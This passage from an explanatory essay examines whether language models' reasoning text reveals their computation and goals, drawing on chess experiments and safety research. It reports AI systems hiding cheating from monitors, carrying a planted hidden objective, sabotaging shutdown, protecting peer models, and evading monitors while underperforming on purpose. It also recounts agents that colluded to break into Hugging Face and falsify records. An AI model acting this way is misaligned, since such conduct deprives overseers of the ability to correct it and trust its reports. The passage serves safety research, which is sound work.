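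By contrast, a model trained on solutions copied from unrelated problems answered 82% of the problems in the training range correctly, compared with 88% for the model without any working. It solved the short problems in its layers, without using the text, and failed on most of the long ones.

Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that every training question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When they kept the text of a problem but asked about an earlier quantity, the model more often included unnecessary steps. In one set-up, the share of correct solutions with such steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity the original question asked for. As in CoinRun, the model's behaviour looked purposeful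 only while two aims coincided, as they had throughout training.

These models have 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the researchers warn against extrapolating directly to the largest systems. They also did not measure faithfulness, so an invalid solution might be an accurate record of a faulty calculation that happened to reach the right number.

### Testing the tests

Researchers usually can't measure faithfulness directly because they don't know what the network computed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that no gold standard exists and that all current metrics are proxies. For some metrics, researchers edit the reasoning text or the prompt and check whether the answer changes. For others, they make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and check whether it still gives the same answer.

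*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark for testing faithfulness metrics. Its tasks are designed so that the output reveals which intermediate computations the model must have carried out. A reasoning text can therefore be labelled as faithful or unfaithful without looking inside the network. The benchmark contains 3,066 labelled texts from 10 models on 13 tasks.

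Most of the metrics did little better than guessing, and they did worse on longer texts. Given a randomly chosen faithful text and a randomly chosen unfaithful one, the best metric scores the faithful text higher 70% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. For single steps in the reasoning, a different metric did best, at 59%. Neither worked reliably across settings, and both needed a lot of computing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) objects that the labels remain tied to particular, specially constructed tasks. That does limit how far the scores generalise, but if a metric fails where the right answer is available, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Results that rest on such metrics need some caution, whether they find the reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

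In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for the part of a model's computation that the model can put into words. The lens measures how a pattern in the network's internal numbers affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to express at a given moment, whether or not it does so.

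The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say it lies within a band of intermediate layers. The model can report the contents of the J-space and reason with them flexibly, while most of its processing happens outside it. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate thought.

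If Gurnee and colleagues are right, the text would leave out most of the computation even if the model reported everything it could. That would fit the addition example, in which Haiku gave no sign of being able to describe its own method. But the part a model can report may matter most for plans, since the model can also use it for deliberate reasoning. The lens might also make some omissions easier to detect, because an observer could compare the concepts the model was ready to express with those in its text.

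### Informative although unfaithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that these findings do not make reasoning text useless as evidence. METR suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad that the model uses when it needs to, rather than as a narrative of its thoughts. The practical question is then whether the scratchpad contains enough to reveal the behaviour an observer cares about.

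METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. It gave the models a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. The clues in Anthropic's earlier tests were easy enough to understand without written reasoning. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer when it had to answer immediately.

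METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The models did not reliably meet the strict standard of faithfulness, which required them to admit using a clue, even when the clue was hard. METR therefore added a more relaxed standard, which a text could also meet by showing every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. This text meets the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is false. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard.

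METR then gave the reasoning text to OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clue or telling it whether there was one, and asked whether the original model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Even when the clue was trivial, it identified about 99% of the runs that had one. The reasoning text in such runs may never mention the clue, but an answer that appears without a derivation is a reason to suspect that the model used one.

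The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. The runs with clues used problems that the model could not solve, and the runs without clues used problems that it had solved at least once in ten attempts, so the monitor may have benefited from the difference in difficulty. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Prompting the models to disguise their reasoning did not change the results much, but METR describes these attempts as modest.

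When the behaviour is rare, most of the monitor's flags would be false alarms. If a model used a hidden clue in one run out of a thousand, a monitor with these error rates would nearly always catch that run, but it would also flag about 38 runs in which the model hadn't used one. Someone would then have to check all 39 to find the real case.

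## Language models that reason about chess in words

A chess engine can score every legal move, whereas METR's monitor had to judge mathematics in which only the final answer could be checked exactly. Researchers can therefore train a language model to explain its chess moves, then compare each explanation with the move and check the move against the engine's score.

### Training on moves and training on lines

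In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to reason about chess in words. They first fine-tuned it, training it further on examples. One version learned mainly from positions paired only with the best move. Another learned mainly from lines of best play, four to six plies long, that ended with the expected change in the engine's score. These examples contained no prose, but the researchers mixed in smaller amounts of other data, including written explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model reasoned in words before answering and was rewarded for its answer.

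In the main test, the model had to produce a move in each of 400 positions without seeing a list of the legal ones. Stockfish ranked the legal moves from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning out of 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and fit with the final answer, and the last column of the table shows the average of these three scores.

| Fine-tuned mainly on | Legal moves played | Average rank of legal moves | Moves mentioned in the text that were legal | Reasoning score before and after reinforcement learning |
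|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best moves | 98% | 0.82 | 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Lines of play | 93% | 0.75 | 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Single moves, then lines | 98% | 0.83 | 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

On the same test, gpt-oss-120b itself played legal moves 94% of the time, with an average rank of 0.66. The two versions trained mainly on one kind of example performed more similarly on other tasks, such as picking the best of five moves. The researchers call their overall performance comparable.

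The first version's reasoning stopped matching its moves. In one example, the model considers moving its king to f2, then considers making its rooks more active, and finally answers b2b3, a pawn move that its text never mentions. The judge gave this text 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. Yet the share of moves mentioned in the text that were legal rose from 48% to 83% during reinforcement learning, so a reader who checked only whether the text described possible moves would have thought the reasoning was improving.

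Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on lines of play teaches a model to put into words how positions change and what they are worth. Training on single moves may produce a model that chooses moves well internally but explains them poorly, so that it rationalises a move it has "already decided". This would fit the earlier finding that models can write pages of reasoning after settling on an answer. But the explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't examine the internals of either version to see when it had chosen its move.

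The advantage of lines also depended on the amount of training. With a quarter as much fine-tuning data, the reasoning score fell from 4.2 to 2.4 for the model trained on lines and from 4.6 to 2.1 for the one trained on single moves. These averages combine fit with two other qualities, so they don't show how much of the drop came from inconsistency. All the experiments started from the same base model, and another might behave differently.

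### Search put into words

The most direct way to combine an engine's search with readable text is to write the search out in sentences. Dionisopoulos and colleagues built a program that did this. It used Stockfish to choose candidate moves, followed the replies to each, and compared the results by minimax. It then described the search tree in prose, using a large stock of phrases. When a branch looked bad, it wrote something like "No, I don't like this direction" with the score beside it. Every statement in these examples came from a real calculation.

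Fine-tuning on them worked badly. After reinforcement learning, the model played a legal move 67% of the time, and its legal moves had an average rank of 0.53, compared with about 0.5 for random legal moves. About 46% of its moves were trivial, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board. The model trained on single best moves, with the same amount of fine-tuning data, played a legal move 93% of the time, with an average rank of 0.71.

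The researchers think the wording caused this. They trained a smaller model on each kind of data and measured the share of tokens it predicted with more than 99.5% confidence. The share was 71% for verbalised searches and 29% for single best moves. The model had memorised the stock phrases but often could not confidently predict the moves and scores among them. The datasets had the same number of tokens, so the verbalised searches also contained less chess. Small amounts of this data did no obvious harm, and the researchers included it in the mixtures used to train their best models.

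The text of a model trained this way could easily mislead a reader. In the training examples, a score of −464 centipawns came from Stockfish. When the model writes a similar number, it has predicted a plausible token, and nobody knows whether it has compared any positions. An engine's alpha-beta search guarantees that the score at the root follows from the scores at the leaves, but when a language model writes out the same search, the root score may not follow from the others.

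In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on reasoning that consisted only of moves, with no prose. To make the reasoning examples, they sampled several continuations from one of their own models, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and listed the branches one after another. The model then had to choose the best branch. A chess player can read such a list, and a simple program can check whether the chosen move appears in it. But the list gives no more reason for preferring a branch than an engine's principal variation does, and it lacks the score that an engine prints.

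### Agreement and cause

Dionisopoulos and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but the judge assessed only whether the text agreed with the move, not whether the text influenced the choice of move. The measure is also only an approximate test of agreement. Two of the researchers scored samples without knowing which model had written them, and their scores had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with the judge's faithfulness scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

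Researchers can test whether the text affects the move by editing it, as Lanham and colleagues did. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports such a test on a board game. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a model's reasoning as preliminary description of the board, analysis of a candidate move, final decision or general comment. The researchers cut out segments, ran the model again on what was left, and counted how often its final move changed. They conclude that the text drives the choice, mainly through the shallowest evaluation of each candidate. The deeper lines in the text resembled a tree search but had little effect on the decision. An engine's choice, by contrast, depends on the deepest positions it searches.

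Deletion tests can also mislead, since a model may fail simply because its input looks unfamiliar. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes experiments on a chess model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Swapping or randomising the content of this reasoning barely affected performance, and removing it did slight harm, but setting it to exactly zero made performance collapse. The zeroing test alone would have suggested that the content was essential. The model was a weak player that matched Stockfish's first choice only 9–10% of the time, and each version was trained only once, so the result is mainly useful as a warning about method.

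A better test would change what the text claims while keeping its form:

1. The model writes its reasoning about a position with two serious candidate moves. The researchers cut the text just before it announces a decision.
2. They reverse one claim that counts in favour of the preferred move, for example by stating that the opponent can block a check when it can't.
3. They make the model answer immediately, so that it has no chance to notice the error and correct it in writing.
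4. They repeat this with equally long edits to irrelevant claims, and with the original text, because a model that draws its tokens at random will sometimes change its move anyway.

If reversing the claim makes the model switch to the other candidate move much more often than the irrelevant edits do, the move depends on the claim. The researchers should also have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If it still plays the same move, it didn't need the text to find that move, even if a false statement in the text can make it switch.

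### Explanations built from an engine's answer

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) got good results by training a language model on written explanations of an engine's answers. For each chess puzzle, Stockfish supplied the solution and, except for mates in one, its principal variation. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model from Google, then wrote four to ten sentences of analysis that arrived at the solution. The researchers told it to pretend that it was discovering the move and never to reveal that it had been given the answer. They call this feigned discovery. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on about 39,600 of these explanations, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct first move.

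The resulting model, C1-4B, solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, up from near zero. Its teacher solved 40.8% without being given the answers. The instruction to explain the answers as if discovering them seems to have helped. In a smaller test, with 8,000 explanations, accuracy was about 20% with the instruction and 16.3% without it.

Tang and colleagues say their method transfers the engine's reasoning process as well as its answer, but a principal variation contains only the best line the search found. The reasons in the explanations came from Gemini, which was writing a plausible route to a move it already had. Unlike Gemini, C1-4B has to find the move itself, and its text may help it do so, though the researchers didn't test this by intervening on the text. They suspect that the explanations of harder puzzles fail to capture the real logic, because reinforcement learning raised accuracy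 on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65% but lowered it on expert puzzles from 26% to 22%. The drop on expert puzzles could easily be chance, since there were only 100 puzzles at each level.

### How well general models play

A recent comparison of general models used the same test and gave every model a list of the pieces and legal moves with each puzzle.

| Model | All puzzles | Beginner | Expert | Back-rank mates | Average tokens written |
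|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 95% | 31% | 100% | 12,193 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 88% | 44% | 92% | 3,182 |
| C1-4B | 48.1% | 65% | 22% | 84% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.8% | 65% | 19% | 32% | 6,418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 32% | 11% | 52% | 3,227 |

These scores date from March 2026. The developers have released newer models since, so the best general models may well score higher now. The scores of the general models tested in March varied widely, and most were below 31%.

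Puzzles also measure only part of playing strength, since a player has to get through a whole game without a serious mistake. Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. The best reasoning model they knew of was OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament between language models in 2025. Their own model did badly against o3 in full games, probably because they had trained it mostly on positions from the middle and end of the game. One older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, plays at an estimated rating of around 1700 by predicting the next move without any reasoning text. Stockfish was rated 3652 on a computer chess list in April 2026. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, but that could not account for a gap of this size.

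### One position, two readings

In the position with the free bishop and the back-rank mate, White can capture the bishop with Rxb1 or give checkmate with Rd8. An engine that has searched a single ply would print a score of "mate in 1" and a line of one move, Rd8.

A reasoning model might write the following paragraph, which is invented for this example:

> The bishop on b1 has no defender, so Rxb1 wins a piece. But Black's king on g8 can't move up because its own pawns occupy f7, g7 and h7, and the bishop can't reach e8 or f8 to block a check, so Rd8 is checkmate. Winning the game matters more than winning a bishop, so the move is Rd8.

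| What a reader wants to know | From the engine's score and line, with its code | From the invented paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Is the move good? | Yes. It ends the game, and the rules confirm this. | Yes, and the paragraph explains why Black has no escape. A reader can check each claim on the board. |
| What caused it? | The program found a finished game and gave it the terminal score, which beat its estimate for Rxb1. | Perhaps this argument. The model may also have recognised a familiar pattern before writing a word. |
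| What is the player aiming for? | Checkmate ranks above any amount of material, in this position and every other. | A stated preference for winning over material, in this game. |

A beginner would learn far more from the paragraph. The engine's output leaves out the pawns around the king, so the reader has to work out their importance from the board.

The engine's record is much stronger evidence of what caused the move, because anyone with the code can predict what a change would do. If a programmer lowered the value of checkmate from 200 to 5, below the +6.2 for Rxb1, an engine searching one ply would take the bishop. Researchers could test the model's paragraph in a similar way by changing the sentence about blocking to "the bishop can return to f8 to block", removing everything after it, and making the model choose a move. If the model switched to Rxb1, that would be evidence that it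 relied on that sentence. If it still played Rd8, it probably found the mate another way.

The paragraph's statement about winning is the hardest part to interpret. Tang and colleagues rewarded C1-4B for matching Stockfish's move and fine-tuned it on text written by a model playing the part of a grandmaster. A model trained this way could write the same sentence whether it was trying to checkmate or to give the expected answer to a puzzle, because both aims lead to the same move when the solution is mate. A researcher could distinguish the two aims by telling the model that under today's rules, capturing a bishop wins the game at once. A model trying to win would take the bishop, while one reproducing the usual answer would still play Rd8.

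## What reasoning text has revealed about models' goals

In the invented paragraph about the back-rank mate, the model stated a preference for winning over material, but one position could not show whether that preference held in others. Real models also state aims in their reasoning text. The hint experiments tested whether the text names what influenced an answer. Text that leaves out such an influence may still reveal what the model is trying to do. Kasparov had no such text in 1997, when he misread Deep Blue's intentions from its moves. A stated aim may still hold only for one episode, however, and it is much better evidence when something other than the text supports it.

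### Stated plans to cheat

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI reasoning model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests. It found flaws that let it pass without writing working code, and its plan to exploit them often appeared in its reasoning text before it acted.

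The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for this cheating. It caught 95% of the cases when it could read the reasoning text and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The text disclosed an immediate intention, which could be checked unusually well because anyone could open the code and see whether the model had solved the problem. The cheating spread across many training tasks, so it was more than an accident of one run. But those tasks shared the same flaws and the same kind of reward, and the transcripts could not show whether the model would look for shortcuts without either.

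The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. After a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks properly. After more of it, the model still cheated at a substantial rate but no longer stated its intention, so the monitor missed most cases.

A commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong thread about a later incident, explains that if training penalises visible cheating but also rewards finishing the task, the highest-scoring behaviour is to cheat without showing it. The commenter conjectures that a separate training phase that rewarded only readable reasoning would avoid this conflict. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure on reasoning text, even if the resulting model behaves somewhat worse.

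The experiment also affects how to interpret reasoning text that states no bad intention. The absence is some evidence that the model had none if the developer left the reasoning alone during training, as Pachocki advocates, but hardly any if the developer trained heavily against such statements.

### An objective planted for auditors

Researchers rarely know a model's real goal, so they can't tell whether they have inferred it correctly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by deliberately training a goal into a model. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's outputs during training, even where those scores were biased.

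The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing such biases, for instance that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to avoid admitting this when asked. Afterwards the model also exploited biases it had only read about and never been rewarded for exploiting. The planted objective counts as a goal in the sense used here, rather than a collection of habits, because a single aim predicted the model's behavior in new cases.

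Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers down into patterns that often match a recognisable topic.

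The teams inferred a lasting goal and could check their answer against the one the researchers had planted. The model's own account was of little help, as expected, because it had been trained not to confess. The task was easier than a real audit in one way, since the training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. There might be no such documents for a goal that emerged by accident, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right.

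### Shutdown and unfinished maths problems

A model that resists shutdown might seem to have a lasting goal to keep running. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. According to Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

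Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined this result in 2025, mainly with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the reasoning the model produced immediately after the shutdown notice. Whenever it failed to comply despite an earlier message telling it to, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. The user had asked for two incompatible things, and the model seemed unsure which came first. If so, clearer instructions should remove the resistance, so the researchers tried several versions.

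| Situation | Runs in which Gemini went straight ahead with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the maths problems and does not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The user adds that a shutdown notice may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| The user adds that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
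| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The 7% looks worse than it is because the researchers counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. In many of the other runs, the model only tried to hand in answers early or save results, without sabotaging anything. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. With the two clearest sets of instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

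Gemini's reasoning text suggested that it intended to finish the maths, and researchers tested this by changing the instructions. This test would have worked even if the text had been unfaithful, because a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced replacement, whatever it had written. Google DeepMind concludes that this setting provides little evidence of self-preservation as a goal in itself, but does not rule out a mild preference of that kind.

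Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that in Palisade's own follow-up, stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought neither a survival drive nor ambiguous instructions could fully explain the resistance. The Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own.

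The wording and position of an instruction can strongly affect whether a model obeys it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. The researchers had expected the opposite.

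A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that "ambiguity" misses the worrying part. Almost any task is harder to complete after a shutdown, which gives a capable system a reason to prevent one. In the reader's view, Gemini followed exactly this reasoning and gave way only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that it matters whether a model adopts a goal from its instructions or carries the same goal from one setting to the next. In the first case, a developer can write that shutdown always comes first, and the model will probably obey. The reader answered that if every new session leads a model to the same conclusion about shutdown, the danger is much the same.

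The researcher and the reader agree about the experiment but disagree about what it predicts. The researcher's distinction seems right on the narrower question of what Gemini was aiming at, because Gemini stopped resisting as soon as the maths no longer depended on resistance. The reader's argument doesn't require a survival goal, so an experiment that fails to find one doesn't refute it.

More recent results are mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials run by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with before. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task. A Google DeepMind team had separately found that without such language, models almost never schemed to preserve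 themselves. Both findings could be correct, because protecting another model is a different behaviour from protecting oneself.

### When a model suspects a test

Gemini's text also contained a complication. In 33% of the runs in which it did not comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge, a puzzle that it was supposed to get past. Among the smaller number of such runs in which the user had told it to comply, the share was 89%. (Gemini 2.5 Pro did the sorting, and people checked a sample of its verdicts.)

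Researchers call a model's suspicion that it is being tested evaluation awareness. It weakens inferences from reasoning text because the model may be acting on beliefs about the test, in which case its behaviour reveals less about what it would do outside one. Both bad and good behaviour become ambiguous. A model might disable an off switch because it thinks the exercise calls for it, rather than because it wants to keep running, and a model that complies might do so only while it thinks someone is checking.

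An invented example shows how much evidence can be lost when a model suspects a test. Suppose one model always accepts shutdown, and another resists half the time when it believes the situation is real but never when it suspects a test. If the second model never suspects a test, it has about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of complying ten times in a row, so ten compliant runs would nearly rule it out. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, its chance of complying in any one run is 95% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), and its chance of complying ten times in a row is about 60% (0.95^10). The first model would always comply, so ten compliant runs would barely distinguish the two.

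Reasoning text helps a little, since researchers can set aside the runs in which the model mentions suspecting a test. But such a suspicion takes little reasoning, and the hint experiments show that short considerations like this often influence an answer without appearing in the text. A model may therefore suspect a test without mentioning it. The Google DeepMind team removed the reason to resist by moving the shutdown to the end of the task. Researchers can learn more about that reason from this change than from another thousand runs of the original test, though a suspicious model could behave differently in the new version too.

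### The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own target, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. This gave investigators a large body of reasoning text from an incident that caused real harm.

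For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

To find out why agents joined the intrusion, the investigators had AI systems label the reasons in the reasoning text of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

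| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target of the task reset | 25 |
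| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were labeled as primarily trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as primarily looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to inspect the labels carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the intrusion would help them and were hoping to find something useful.

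The agents were more plausibly after the scorer than the answers, although the break-in alone might have suggested the answers. The test's developers estimated that 30–40% of its targets could not be attacked in the way the instructions required, and most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had such a target. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the required answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so more answers would not have solved their problem. In the two days before the break-in, most of the agents' messages were about ways to mislead the scorer.

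These messages are a partial check on the reasoning text. The same agents wrote both, but other agents acted on the messages. The investigators searched the transcripts for the sources of 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the traffic.

The text also shows that the agents had not misunderstood what they were supposed to do, a possibility the shutdown experiments left open. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for any agent that had concluded the intrusion was an intended part of the task, and found none. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Ethical doubts occasionally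 changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences.

Agents also tampered with the records of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified results, although all those the investigators found were small and obvious trials. The agents showed no comparable interest in altering their reasoning text, and most seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it. METR is unsure why. One suggestion is that OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, so the models never learned to take into account who might see it. If so, the text was informative for the reason Baker and colleagues gave for not training on it.

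It is unclear how far these motives extend beyond this episode. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, and wrote that they were doing so for their peers. A system that aimed only at its own score would have had no reason to do this, though several of these agents already believed that their own score was lost. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the models to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior. All the agents were also taking the same test under nearly the same instructions, so even 1,300 transcripts cover only a narrow range of circumstances.

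The investigators could not widen that range. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, so nobody could change its instructions and run it again, as the Google DeepMind team had done with Gemini. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded three questions that bear directly on lasting goals: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Shortly before this investigation began, METR had called for inquiries to establish what "motives" lay behind an incident and how these arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

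The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, to do most of the reading. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, and they were less confident in their findings than they would have been about a simpler incident.

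Outsiders have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, and the rest appear as paraphrases. In the LessWrong thread, several readers argued that the inquiry was not truly independent because OpenAI controlled its scope and redactions. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions and that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they have marked it.

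Still, the broad conclusion about the agents' immediate intentions looks fairly secure. Thousands of messages, the direction of the agents' work and their own reasoning all point to the scorer. The exact percentages are much less certain, and the investigation could establish very little about lasting goals.

### Monitorability in late 2026

Investigations after the fact depend on the reasoning text remaining informative, and developers have begun to measure whether it does. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning text for legibility and coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models of the time scored highly on both. But the test covered only what models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend combining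 it with tests on models that are trying to be evasive.

Guan and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, instead asked how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which applied six of their evaluations to 12 models, describes three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something that may influence the model, such as adding a hint or an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The monitor has to detect the influence.
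- Process evaluations test whether the text reveals the steps needed to solve the task.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the text predicts some property of the final response.

The monitor sees the reasoning text and some information about the task, but not the final answer. Intervention evaluations come closest to testing for an aim, because an incentive to fail gives the model an aim that the researchers know and the monitor doesn't. But that aim is an immediate intention that the researchers supplied for a single task. None of the three types of evaluation tests what a model would pursue across many settings.

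In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models on tests of this general kind. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's description of a "substantial decrease" and reports that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this with and without an incentive for Astra to evade the monitor.

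With that incentive, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument that a model has to write out a long plan, and METR's finding that hard clues left clear traces in the text. But deciding to underperform on a test can also take little reasoning.

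Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. According to Forkast, it scored 60.9% on tests of such control, up from 16.1% for Sol. More control lets a model leave things out, but it doesn't necessarily make the text less informative. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what the models had to control and which evaluation the researchers used.

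Because of these changes, reasoning text that shows no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence than it was a year earlier. An admission of misbehaviour has lost less of its value as evidence, because a model that can leave out an incriminating plan has little reason to invent one. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment that go beyond its reasoning text.

Forecasts differ on how long reasoning text will stay useful. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that the text will very probably stop serving its present function within a year. A contributor to the LessWrong thread thinks such forecasts are too strong, because the reasoning from the Hugging Face incident is still reasonably readable and models don't yet seem close to devising elaborate schemes without writing them down. Much depends on what developers build. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports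 OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that Astra's design worried them less than the precedent it set, since competitors might extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

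## Which kind of visibility says more about an agent's goals

If reasoning text stops being useful, observers of language models will have to rely more on behaviour, which is a poor guide to goals on its own. A chess player who loses every game may be a weak player trying to win or a skilled one trying to lose. Someone who saw only the moves could defend either explanation, however many games they watched.

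### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

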